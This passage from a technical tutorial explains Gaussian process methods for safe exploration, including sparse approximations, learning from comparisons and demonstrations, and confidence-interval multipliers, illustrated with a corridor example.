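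This is a rank-one update, so called because the matrix of corrections to c is a multiple of one column times its own transpose.

Suppose the agent has established that cell 2 is safe to enter and takes a safety reading there. The posterior covariance between cells 2 and 3 is 0.211, and the predicted variance of the reading is 0.116 + 0.01 = 0.126. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives 1.68, so the posterior mean at cell 3 moves by 1.68 times the difference between the reading and its predicted value of 0.492.

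- A reading of 0.5 is 0.008 above the prediction and raises the mean at cell 3 from 0.222 to 0.236.
- A reading of 0.3 is 0.192 below the prediction and lowers the mean at cell 3 to −0.101.

In both cases the variance at cell 3 falls from 0.459 to 0.104, so the standard deviation becomes 0.323. The ratio is greater than 1 because a low reading in cell 2 both lowers the estimated level and steepens the estimated decline.

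The agent could have calculated the figure of 0.323 before it moved, which is useful for deciding whether a measurement is worth moving for. But the standard deviation at cell 3 would fall to 0.323 even if the reading in cell 2 were −2. That reading would be seven standard deviations from the predicted value, which suggests that the kernel or the noise level is wrong. Surprising data make the agent less certain only if it also revises those settings.

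An agent in a world with S states can store the whole S × S covariance matrix and update it with about S² operations per reading, however many readings it has already taken. It can instead store L and add a row for each reading. Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, derives this extension for a whole block of new points. For one reading, the new row is v followed by √(k(x, x) + σₙ² − vᵀv), which takes about N²/2 operations to compute. For cell 2, the row is (0.604, 0.721, 0.354). Over 1,000 readings, extending L takes about 250 times fewer operations than recomputing it from scratch after each one.

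### What goes wrong with many readings

Even so, the total computation grows with the cube of the number of readings, and the memory with the square. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training readings from a robot arm, and the covariance matrix for these readings would take about 16 gigabytes in double precision. They considered that the exact method required too much computation, so they used an approximation built on 4,096 of the readings.

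Numerical accuracy suffers as well, because an exploring agent keeps returning to the same places. Two readings from the same cell give K two identical rows, so K has no inverse. Adding σₙ²I makes the matrix invertible, but it can still be ill-conditioned, meaning that small rounding errors cause large errors in the solution. The usual measure is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For m readings in a single cell it is 1 + mv/σₙ², where v is the prior variance. A thousand readings in one cell give a condition number of about 100,000 in the corridor and about 18 million with the Mars settings. At 18 million, single-precision arithmetic may leave no correct digits.

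*Fast and accurate conditioning for large-scale Gaussian process prediction problems* (2026) reports that its approximation becomes more accurate as the measurement noise grows, because more noise makes the matrix better conditioned. The approximation therefore works less well with accurate sensors, whose low noise makes the equations hard to solve.

If the noise is Gaussian, the agent can replace m readings at the same state with their average, using a noise variance of σₙ²/m, without changing the posterior. The matrix then has at most one row per distinct state, so an agent on a grid of a few thousand cells can use the exact formulas indefinitely. Averaging does not help when the states are distinct but very close together, as on a fine grid, or when there are too many of them. In those cases the designer needs an approximation, and the main safety concern is whether it underestimates the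 variance.

### Inducing points

One approach summarises the data through the function's values at M chosen locations, called inducing points, where M is much smaller than N. Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, call this the de facto standard for large datasets. The cost falls from N³ to NM², as *Lightweight Gaussian Process Inference in C++ on Metal and CUDA* (2026) notes in its comparison of methods. In the version due to Michalis Titsias, which Lin sets out, the variance is

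σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k_Z(s)ᵀ[K_Z⁻¹ − (K_Z + CCᵀ/σₙ²)⁻¹]k_Z(s),

where K_Z holds the prior covariances among the inducing points, k_Z(s) those between s and the inducing points, and C those between the inducing points and the measured states. The first term in the brackets is the reduction the agent would get from knowing the function exactly at the inducing points. The second gives back some variance because it knows those values only approximately.

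The corridor shows how much the locations matter. These are the estimates for safety at cell 3 from the original two readings:

| Inducing points | Mean at cell 3 | Standard deviation at cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 0 and 1 | 0.222 | 0.678 |
| Cell 1 only | 0.570 | 0.796 |
| Cell 3 only | 1.676 | 0.144 |

With an inducing point in every measured cell, the result is exact. With only one, in cell 1, the standard deviation is too large, but the mean is too high because a single point cannot represent the downward trend. If the only one is in cell 3, the agent would be almost certain that a cell it has never visited is very safe. This is because the approximation models each reading as a scaled value of g(3) plus a little noise, even though g(0) and g(1) can vary separately from g(3).

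Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, find the same fault in a widely used variant, which in their example has almost no posterior variance at an inducing point far from the data. They add that such points become more likely in higher dimensions. Titsias chooses the locations by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, and this bound would be much higher for cell 1 than for cell 3. Software that spreads the points over a fixed grid lacks this protection, so a safe explorer should put its inducing points at states it has measured.

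When an agent fits its hyperparameters using too few inducing points, the standard variational bound underfits and tends to overestimate the noise variance, according to *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025). The agent could then mistake a real dip in safety for noise. Bui and colleagues tighten the bound by allowing smaller conditional variances at the training points, without adding computation. This improves the fit on their benchmarks, but a tighter bound on the likelihood does not guarantee that the posterior variance is large enough at a particular unvisited state.

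The number of inducing points that suffices depends on smoothness. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) studies a model that updates after every observation, with inducing variables fixed in advance. For T observations in d dimensions and smoothness s, it proves good predictive performance when the number of inducing variables grows like T^(d/(d+2s)). With d = 2 and s = 2, this is the cube root of T, so 10,000 observations would need about 22 inducing variables, multiplied by some constant. The result bounds the total prediction loss over the run, whereas a safety constraint applies to each state separately. *Inverse-Free Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2026) removes the remaining matrix inversions and, with a suitable rescaling of the problem, performs about as well as the standard method.

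### Random features

A stationary kernel is an average of cosine waves over random frequencies. For the squared-exponential kernel in one dimension, the frequencies are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ. Drawing a limited number of frequencies and giving each a sine and a cosine with unknown weights approximates the GP with an ordinary linear model, whose computation time grows only linearly with the number of readings.

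A limited number of weights can represent only a limited variety of functions. Once the readings far outnumber the weights, they determine every weight, and the variance becomes small everywhere, even where the agent has no data. Wenger and colleagues cite this "variance starvation" as an example of overconfidence in approximate GPs. In the corridor, a single frequency of 0.5 has two weights, which the two readings almost determine. The standard deviation at cell 5 drops to 0.22, while the exact value is 0.98. One frequency is an extreme case, but it shows why random features are a poor basis for safety estimates.

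They are safer in a supporting role. Lin describes pathwise conditioning, which draws a random function f from the prior and corrects it to agree with the data:

f(s) + k(s)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹(y − f_X − ε),

where f_X lists the values of f at the measured states and ε is simulated noise. Random features supply only the prior draw, while the correction uses the true kernel. The spread of many such samples estimates the standard deviation at any state. With 50 samples the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percent, so an agent that uses it for safety should allow for that.

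### Iterative solvers

Another approach keeps the exact model and solves its equations approximately. The vector α = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y minimises a quadratic function, and the conjugate gradient method approaches it step by step. Each step needs only a matrix-vector product, which takes about N² operations. A program can recompute the matrix entries as it needs them, so memory use grows in proportion to N instead of N². *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist* (2026) describes regression using such products as well established.

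Revisited states raise the condition number, which increases the number of steps the method needs. *A scalable Bayesian framework for modern sea-level inference* (2026) notes that the number of steps can approach the number of data points. The usual remedy is preconditioning, which multiplies the equations by an approximate inverse that is quick to compute. The paper's method solves the equations once for the posterior mean and once more for each posterior sample, but it avoids assembling a dense matrix, which would take 28 hours at the paper's largest scale.

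Stopping the solver early can make the mean too high or too low. The variance is never too small, apart from rounding errors, if the solver starts from zero and solves separately for each state's k(s), because the amount it subtracts from the prior variance then grows with every step. In the corridor, conjugate gradients reach the exact answer in two steps. Stopping after one step gives a safety mean of 0.702 at cell 2 instead of 0.492, which overestimates the cell's safety by 0.21.

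Lin replaces conjugate gradients with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step. One test gave each method ten minutes to fit 10,000 noisy readings of a wavy function. When the readings were evenly spread over a wide range, conjugate gradients and stochastic gradient descent both recovered the exact solution, but 1,024 inducing points were too few to summarise the data. When the readings were crowded together, 20 inducing points were enough, but conjugate gradients failed to converge, and stochastic gradient descent was accurate except at the edges of the data. Errors there are serious for a safe explorer, because the cells it might enter next are at the edge of what it has measured.

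The approach best suited to safety treats unfinished computation as another source of uncertainty. In *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022) split the variance into one part due to limited data and another due to limited computation. Their method conditions on a few weighted sums of the readings instead of all the readings. If the corridor agent used only the sum 1.0 × y(0) + 0.8 × y(1), the safety mean at cell 2 would be 0.702, the same as after one step of conjugate gradients. The variance would be 0.439, of which 0.116 is the exact posterior variance and 0.323 comes from the unfinished computation. The standard deviation would therefore be 0.662 instead of 0.340, large enough to cover the error in the mean.

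The 2022 method needed time proportional to N², while the 2024 version by Wenger and colleagues needs time proportional to N. They used it to fit a model to 1.8 million data points in a few hours on a single graphics processor. They also prove that, for fixed settings, its variance is never below that of the exact GP. However, if the lengthscale is too long, the exact variance is already too small, so the approximate variance can also be too small.

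## Learning from comparisons, demonstrations and pass-or-fail outcomes

The exact posterior formulas require every reading to be a function value plus Gaussian noise, but much useful data does not have this form. A geologist can usually tell which of two outcrops in rover photographs is more interesting, but may struggle to give either a score. An expert driver provides a route but no numbers, and a crash shows that g was below the threshold but not by how much. In each case the agent can keep its GP prior and change only the likelihood, which is the probability of the observation given the function values. The posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the agent has to approximate it.

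### Comparisons

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, assume that a person comparing A with B perceives each reward with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_c and picks the larger. This gives the probit likelihood

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (√2 σ_c)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ_c = 0.5 and A is better by 0.5, the person picks A 76 percent of the time. Work on language models usually uses a logistic curve instead, 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), known as the Bradley–Terry model.

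Unlike the logarithm of a Gaussian density, log Φ is not quadratic. It falls steeply when the difference is negative and is almost flat when the difference is large and positive. The answer "A" therefore removes most of the possibilities in which B is much better and hardly changes the rest, which leaves a lopsided distribution.

The Laplace approximation finds the peak of this distribution and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature there. Suppose the agent has no reward readings, and an operator with σ_c = 0.5 looks at photographs and prefers cell 3 to cell 1.

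1. Write down the negative log posterior, leaving out constants: S(r) = −Σ log Φ(zᵢ) + ½ rᵀK⁻¹r. Here r lists the rewards of the compared states, and zᵢ is the reward difference in comparison i divided by √2 σ_c.
2. Minimise S with Newton's method. S is convex, so the search cannot end in a false minimum. Starting from zero, the estimate of r(3) − r(1) moves to 0.444 and then settles at 0.474, with r(3) = 0.237 and r(1) = −0.237.
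3. Compute W, the matrix of second derivatives of −Σ log Φ(zᵢ) at the minimum. Each comparison adds w to two diagonal entries and subtracts it from the two entries that link the compared states, where w = (λ² + zλ)/(2σ_c²) and λ is the normal density at z divided by Φ(z). Here w = 0.933.
4. Use (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹ as the posterior covariance. The standard deviation of r(3) − r(1) falls from 0.887 to 0.674.
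5. For any other state, compute the mean k(s)ᵀK⁻¹r̂, where r̂ is the minimum from step 2, and the variance k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ(I + WK)⁻¹Wk(s). Cell 5 gets a mean of 0.284 and a standard deviation of 0.938.

Chu and Ghahramani write the variance with W⁻¹, which does not exist here because each row of W sums to zero. The form in step 5, from *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), avoids this inverse.

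For a single comparison, we can also calculate the posterior exactly. The difference has a mean of 0.553 and a standard deviation of 0.693, so the Laplace values are both too low. Laplace's method centres its Gaussian on the posterior's peak, which is not at the mean because the posterior is lopsided. Expectation propagation fits the Gaussian by matching means and variances, so it would get both values exactly right here. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) tested both methods against long sampling runs on pass-or-fail data and favoured expectation propagation. Bıyık and colleagues chose Laplace because it is faster.

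### The undetermined level

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all comparison probabilities unchanged, so only the prior determines the overall level of r. After the operator's answer, the standard deviation of r(3) is still 0.957. Even if the operator compared every pair of cells often enough to determine all the reward differences exactly, the standard deviation of each cell's reward would be 0.68. Intervals extending two standard deviations either side of the mean would then overlap for any two cells whose rewards differed by less than 2.7, although the ranking would be certain.

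An agent comparing two cells should therefore compute the interval for their difference directly, as the Mars rover does for the height difference between two points. In the example, this interval is −0.87 to 1.82. Subtracting the cells' separate bounds gives a wider interval, −3.36 to 4.30, because it counts the shared uncertainty about the level twice.

Bıyık and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward at zero in a reference state s₀. With a prior variance of 1, the kernel becomes k(s, s') − k(s, s₀)k(s₀, s'). The model can still represent the same preferences, but its bounds change. With cell 1 as the reference, the prior standard deviation is 0.47 in cell 2 and 0.99 in cell 5. An agent that seeks high upper bounds would therefore be drawn away from the reference state, whichever state the designer chose.

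The level of r often doesn't matter for planning. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every endless path, so the best policy stays the same. The level matters if the agent can choose to stop early. The level of g always matters for safety, because the threshold is a fixed number. A complete ranking of the corridor's cells from safest to most dangerous would not show that any of them has g above −0.5, so the agent also needs a numerical reading or a cell it already knows to be safe.

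### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

One answer provides at most one bit of information, so it helps to choose the questions well. Bıyık and colleagues pick the pair that maximises

H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)],

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and E averages over the posterior for r. The first term favours questions whose answers the model can't predict. The second penalises questions that the person would find hard to answer even if the reward were known. Comparing an option with itself scores zero.

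One experiment tested the method on a robot arm playing mini-golf. Ten people each gave eight targets distinct scores from 2 to 9, which were hidden from the robot. The GP modelled reward as a function of shot speed and angle. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random test questions, and then rated the shot that each method identified as best.

| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of best shot (1 to 9) |
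|---|---|---|
| GP, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| GP, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear model, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The margins are standard errors, and the GP with chosen questions beat both alternatives at the 5 percent significance level. The first two rows use the same model, so the difference between them shows the benefit of choosing questions. The comparison with the linear model is less fair because some targets were at a medium speed or angle, where a linear reward can't peak. The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers per method, and neither measure tests whether the GP's uncertainty was correct.

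*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, adds a variant for finding only the best option. Every question compares the option with the highest posterior mean against another option. The variant took about 0.12 seconds to choose a question from 1,000 candidate trajectories, compared with 83 seconds for the original method. In a driving simulation, the variant found good trajectories sooner, but the original overtook it after more questions, probably because the variant neglected regions it had wrongly estimated to be poor. In a swimming task with ten features and a truly linear reward, the GP was still behind the linear model after 200 questions.

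### Reward models for language models

Developers train language models on human comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. Most reward models output a single number with no estimate of uncertainty.

One remedy is to keep a pretrained language model fixed and fit a linear reward θᵀz, where z is the model's internal representation of a prompt and response. If each weight in θ has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ, the reward is a GP with kernel zᵀz'/λ. The mathematics is the same as in the corridor example, with learned features in place of distance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation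 to a final layer of about 512 parameters and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to request.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares a Bayesian linear layer of this kind with two types of ensemble and with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network. The training sets contained about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and the test set was the public benchmark RewardBench. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training sets. The layer also depended on good features, since it did worse than methods that adapt the whole network when the base model was general-purpose, and improved substantially when the base model had already been trained to predict preferences.

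For two base models examined in detail, the average calibration error was below 0.1 for the predicted preference probabilities and below 0.01 for their upper and lower bounds. The error for the bounds is easier to keep low because it counts only bounds that fall on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so very wide intervals have zero error. The paper also builds each interval by subtracting the separate bounds of two responses, which made the corridor's interval almost three times too wide.

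Another shortcut has the opposite effect. To save computation, the tested version gives every comparison a weight of 1 in the curvature matrix, although the logistic likelihood never gives a weight above 0.25. This at least halves the standard deviation where comparisons are plentiful but doesn't change it where there are none, so multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor can't correct the error.

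Zhou and Biyik (2026) extend the idea beyond the last layer in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They track uncertainty in a low-dimensional subspace of a neural network's parameters and update it after each comparison.

### Demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes an expert and infers a reward function that would explain the expert's choices. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, put a GP on this reward. They assume that the expert usually chooses good actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

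P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

where s' is the next state. Suppose that in cell 1 moving right has a Q value 1 higher than moving left or staying. The expert moves right with probability 58 percent. If the advantage were 5, the probability would be 99 percent. Because Q includes later rewards, a single step to the right is evidence about all the cells further along.

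The algorithm searches for the reward values u at a set of inducing points and the kernel settings that together maximise the log probability of the expert's actions plus the log density of u under the GP prior. The reward at any other state is k(s)ᵀK⁻¹u. The kernel has a separate weight for each feature, so fitting can shrink the weights of irrelevant features.

One test used a 32 × 32 grid of coloured objects, where being near one colour was good or bad depending on whether a second colour was also near. The method learned rewards from 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, and these rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward. It also did well on grids it had not been trained on. Levine and colleagues acknowledge they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods.

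The method uses a GP but produces no usable uncertainty, because it sets the variance of the reward given u to zero and keeps only the mean. The paper suggests using the variance in future to avoid poorly known regions or to request more demonstrations. The standard variance formula would not be enough, since it gives zero at the inducing points, where the rewards are only inferred from the expert's behaviour. A Laplace approximation for u could supply the missing uncertainty there. The overall level of the reward would still be undetermined, because a constant added to r cancels in Q − V.

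An agent also learns little from demonstrations about places that experts avoid. Lee, Choi and Oh address this by adding demonstrations of what not to do. If the agent has separate reward and safety functions, it also can't tell from the avoidance alone whether an expert stayed out of a crater because it was dangerous or because it offered little reward. The states the expert visited are more informative about safety, and if nothing went wrong there, they can serve as the initial safe set.

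### Pass-or-fail safety outcomes

When the agent learns only whether a state was safe, it can use GP classification. The likelihood of a pass is Φ((g(s) − h)/σ_p), where σ_p describes how unreliable the labels are. The agent can again approximate the posterior with Laplace's method or expectation propagation. If this posterior has mean μ and standard deviation σ at an unvisited state, the state is safe with probability Φ((μ − h)/σ).

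A label carries much less information than a reading of g. For a single corridor cell with no other data, perfectly reliable labels give:

| Observation | Mean of g | Standard deviation of g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pass | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Crash | −1.14 | 0.52 |
| Numerical reading y | 0.99y | 0.10 |

The label provides 0.89 bits of information on average, and the reading provides 3.3 bits. Repeating the test in the same cell adds no information if the labels are reliable.

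A pass-or-fail outcome omits the safety margin, which the agent needs to judge the next cell. If the agent knows only that cell 1 passed, the probability that cell 2 is safe is 90 percent. A reading of 0.8 in cell 1 would raise this to 99 percent, and a reading of −0.4, which is only just safe, would lower it to 62 percent, but a classifier treats both readings as the same pass.

A successful safe explorer observes only passes, so fitting the lengthscale to pass-or-fail labels has the same flaw as fitting it to two similar readings. The probability of a pass in both cell 0 and cell 1 is 0.48 if their values are independent, 0.62 with a lengthscale of 2, and 0.69 if g is completely flat, so maximizing the likelihood would give the flattest function.

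*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) combines pass-or-fail labels with numerical readings. A successful trial provides both, whereas a crash provides only the label. In this report's notation, where safe means g ≥ h, the likelihood of a success is the usual Gaussian density of the reading, restricted to g ≥ h. The likelihood of a crash is 1 for g below h and 0 otherwise. The method also estimates h, along with the kernel settings.

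They used it to tune four controller settings of a jumping quadruped, whose motors shut down mid-jump if they drew too much current. After 50 trials, the best jump reached 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres from earlier manual tuning. That jump drew about 104 amperes, below the model's estimated failure threshold of 112.

The safety results were mixed in simulated benchmarks with 100 trials per run. On a six-dimensional problem, 69 percent of the hybrid model's trials were safe, compared with 81 percent for a method based on GP classification. But the classification method found worse solutions because it searched only near its starting point, so the benchmark does not isolate the value of the margin. The estimated threshold was close to the true one but slightly too permissive on average. Marco and colleagues intend the method for failures that are undesirable but not catastrophic, so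 it does not suit a planetary rover.

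## Setting the width of the confidence interval

For each cell, the agent uses the posterior mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s) to form the interval from μ(s) − bσ(s) to μ(s) + bσ(s), where b is a width multiplier chosen by the designer. A common choice is b = 2, because a Gaussian variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95 percent of the time. In the corridor, this gives cell 2 a lower bound of 0.492 − 2 × 0.340 = −0.19, which is above the threshold of −0.5, so the agent would enter. But the 95 percent applies to each cell at each moment separately, not jointly to all the cells and moments the agent relies on.

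### Why 95 percent at one state is not enough

If six intervals each have a 5 percent chance of missing the true value, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 26 percent. The Mars grid of Wachi and Sui has 1,200 squares, so at the same rate about 60 of its intervals would miss at any given time, and half of those would overestimate safety.

Recomputing the interval over time causes the same problem at a single state. Suppose an agent estimates one fixed value by averaging its readings and recomputes a 95 percent interval after each one. The chance that at least one of the first 100 intervals excludes the true value is about 37 percent, and it approaches certainty as the agent continues. An agent that measures until its lower bound exceeds the threshold, and then moves, will sometimes move because of such an error.

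The agent also chooses which data to collect, which can bias its estimates even when each reading is unbiased. Suppose it leaves an outcrop after a reading that is too low by chance, but measures again after one that is too high. The repeat measurements reduce only the high errors, so its final estimates are too low on average.

The agent therefore needs a stronger guarantee, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality |g(s) − μ(s)| ≤ bσ(s) holds simultaneously at all states and times, however the agent chooses its measurements. Two main results provide this guarantee, one for a function drawn from the GP prior and one for a fixed function with a bounded RKHS norm.

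### A function drawn from the prior

The first theorem of Srinivas and colleagues assumes that the unknown function is a draw from the GP, that the noise is Gaussian with a known variance, and that the set of states D is finite. The multiplier at step t is then

b² = 2 ln(|D| t² π² / 6δ),

where |D| is the number of states. They state it for a reward, but the argument works equally well for g:

1. Given the readings so far, g(s) is Gaussian with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s). The chance that it lies more than b standard deviations from the mean is at most exp(−b²/2).
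2. The chance that any of the |D| intervals misses at step t is at most the sum of the separate chances, |D| exp(−b²/2). This step, called a union bound, does not require the misses to be independent.
3. Step t receives a share 6/(π²t²) of the total failure probability δ. These shares add up to 1 over all steps, because the sum of 1/t² is π²/6. Setting |D| exp(−b²/2) equal to the share and solving for b gives the formula.

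Here the posterior is correct whatever rule the agent uses to choose where to measure, because once the readings are known, their locations are known too.

In the corridor, the agent has two readings and is about to take its third, so t = 3. With δ = 0.05, this step's share of δ is 0.0034, each of the six cells gets 0.00056, and b is 3.87. b grows slowly, to 5.38 at step 100 and 6.89 at step 10,000. With 6,000 cells instead of six, b would be 5.36 at step 3. If the designer wants the bounds for reward and safety to hold together with probability 95 percent, each function gets δ = 0.025, and b at step 3 in the six-cell corridor rises from 3.87 to 4.04.

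A second theorem extends the result to continuous domains, provided the function is unlikely to have very steep slopes. This condition excludes the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2.

### Maximum information gain

The multiplier for a fixed function depends on how much the readings can reveal. For readings at a given set of states, the information gain is

½ ln det(I + K/λ),

where λ is the number added to the diagonal of K, so far always the noise variance σₙ². The maximum information gain γ is the largest value this can take for a given number of readings, over all choices of where to take them.

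In the corridor, with λ = 0.01, a first reading in cell 0 yields 2.31 nats of information (1 nat is 1.44 bits). A second reading yields 0.34 nats in the same cell, 1.59 in cell 1 and 2.31 in cell 5. For two readings, γ is therefore 4.61 nats, while the agent gained 3.89 by measuring in cells 0 and 1.

How fast γ grows depends on the kernel. For n readings in d dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues prove that it grows at most like (ln n)^(d+1) for the squared-exponential kernel. For a Matérn kernel, their bound is a power of n with exponent d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)), which is 0.55 when ν = 5/2 and d = 2. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) cites a later bound with exponent d/(2ν + d), which lowers this value to 0.29. On a finite grid, γ eventually grows only logarithmically.

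These growth rates leave out constants, so a designer can't use them directly in a formula for b. Finding the most informative set of states exactly is computationally hard, but always measuring where the standard deviation is highest yields at least 63 percent of the maximum information gain. Dividing the gain from this strategy by 0.63 gives a usable upper limit on γ.

### A fixed function with a bounded norm

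The second theorem of Chowdhury and Gopalan assumes that the function is fixed, that its norm is at most B, and that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian. This means that the noise has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Noise that always stays between −R and R also qualifies. The multiplier is

b = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where γ is for the readings taken so far.

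The proof splits the error into two parts. Let w = (K + λI)⁻¹k(s) be the weights that the posterior mean gives to the readings. With g_X for the true values at the measured states and n for the noise,

μ(s) − g(s) = [wᵀg_X − g(s)] + wᵀn.

The bracket is the bias, the error that would remain if the readings had no noise. In the RKHS, evaluating g at a state is the same as taking an inner product with the kernel at that state. The bias is therefore the inner product of g with the function Σwᵢk(·, sᵢ) − k(·, s), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to B times the norm of that function. The squared norm works out as

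k(s, s) − 2wᵀk(s) + wᵀKw = σ²(s) − λwᵀw,

which is at most σ²(s). The bias is therefore at most Bσ(s). At cell 2, with B = 2, this limit is 0.680, and the largest bias that a function of norm 2 can actually produce there is 0.597.

A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz limits the noise part:

|wᵀn| ≤ (σ(s)/√λ) · √(nᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹n).

The last factor doesn't depend on s, so a single bound on it covers every state at once. It remains to show that the factor stays small at all times. Consider the quantity

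M = det(I + K/λ)^(−1/2) · exp(nᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹n / 2R²).

M behaves like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or worse. It starts at 1, and its expected value never rises from one reading to the next, even if the agent picks each state after seeing all earlier readings. Such a quantity has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, a result known as Ville's inequality. Taking logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ and at all times,

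nᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹n ≤ R² [ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)].

Adding the two parts gives

b = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Chowdhury and Gopalan derive their version slightly differently, and their derivation requires λ = 1 + 2/T for a run of T steps. They replace the log determinant with its upper bound 2γ, and the extra 1 under their square root accounts for the 2/T in λ.

Their theorem greatly improved on an earlier one by Srinivas and colleagues, which has 300γ ln³(t/δ) under a square root. For the corridor, the earlier formula gives a multiplier of about 308.

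### Using the readings the agent actually took

The log determinant depends only on where the agent has measured, so the agent can compute it instead of using γ, the worst case. In the corridor so far, this lowers b only slightly, from 5.90 to 5.71. The reduction can be much larger when the agent stays in a small area. With the Mars elevation settings, the second term of b would be about 31 after 100 readings far apart, but only 4.5 after 100 readings in one place.

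Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori proved the key inequality in a 2013 thesis. In *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023), Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas remark that researchers on kernel methods had largely overlooked it, and give a simpler proof. They apply the known finite-dimensional result to a finite number of coordinates, then let that number grow. Their bound uses a quantity U, which equals √λ times the b used here.

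In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) observed that control engineers found the published multipliers too large and hard to evaluate, and often replaced them with a constant, which voids the guarantees. They recommended bounds that use the actual log determinant, which is possible because a controller usually needs its bound only after the data have been collected.

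The printed formula, however, is b = B + R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ)), where λ̄ is the larger of 1 and λ. It omits the factor 1/√λ from the derivation, which is harmless when λ is at least 1 but not when λ is smaller. Suppose g is zero everywhere, so B = 0 is a correct limit, and the agent takes one reading with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and λ = 0.01. With δ = 0.05, the interval at that cell would miss the true value about 80 percent of the time. In the corridor with B = 2, the printed formula gives b = 2.27 and a lower bound of −0.28 at cell 2, so the agent would enter the cell relying on a guarantee that does not hold.

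The derivation allows any positive λ, provided the designer fixes it before seeing the readings and uses the same λ for the mean, the standard deviation and b. The choice affects the result at cell 2 considerably, here with B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| λ | Mean | Standard deviation | b | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.340 | 5.71 | −1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.549 | 0.515 | 2.99 | −0.99 |
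| 1 | 0.440 | 0.762 | 2.27 | −1.29 |

A larger λ reduces the multiplier but increases the standard deviation. Of the values compared, the best λ is ten times the true noise variance. For long runs, Whitehouse and colleagues similarly let λ increase with the planned number of steps and obtain better performance guarantees for the optimistic rule of Srinivas and colleagues.

### Comparing the multipliers

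With λ equal to the noise variance, the three rules give these lower bounds on g(2):

| Rule (δ = 0.05) | b | Lower bound at cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | 2 | −0.19 |
| Drawn from the prior, t = 3 | 3.87 | −0.82 |
| Norm at most 2, data-dependent | 5.71 | −1.45 |

With a threshold of −0.5, the agent can enter cell 2 only under the convention. The lower bound clears the threshold for any b up to 2.92. With λ = 0.01, the noise term in the data-dependent rule is already 3.71, so the agent would have to stay out even if B were zero. With λ = 0.1, it could enter if B were at most 1.05. That would be a bold assumption, because any function that passes through both readings has a norm of at least 1.02. A designer who can't justify such a small B has no safety guarantee for entering the cell.

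Under the bounded-norm assumption with B = 2, the allowance for bias alone is 2σ, so the conventional interval has no room for noise. For the least favourable function of norm 2, the conventional interval at cell 2 would miss the true value about 30 percent of the time.

If the designer had fixed the two measurements in advance and needed the bound only once, at cell 2, b = 2.54 would be enough for every function of norm up to 2. The data-dependent multiplier is larger, at 5.71, because it has to cover every cell, every future step and every way of choosing the measurements, and because there is slack in the inequalities.

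If g is drawn from the prior, a smaller multiplier than the joint bound's is enough for safety alone. The corridor has four unvisited cells. If the agent first enters each one only when the posterior probability that it is unsafe is at most δ/4, the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe cell is at most δ. This rule corresponds to b = 2.24 and would admit the agent to cell 2, which has only a 0.2 percent probability of being unsafe given the two readings. The joint bound is still needed to prove how far the agent will eventually explore and to combine intervals from different times. The smaller multiplier also gives no protection if g is a function that the prior makes very unlikely.

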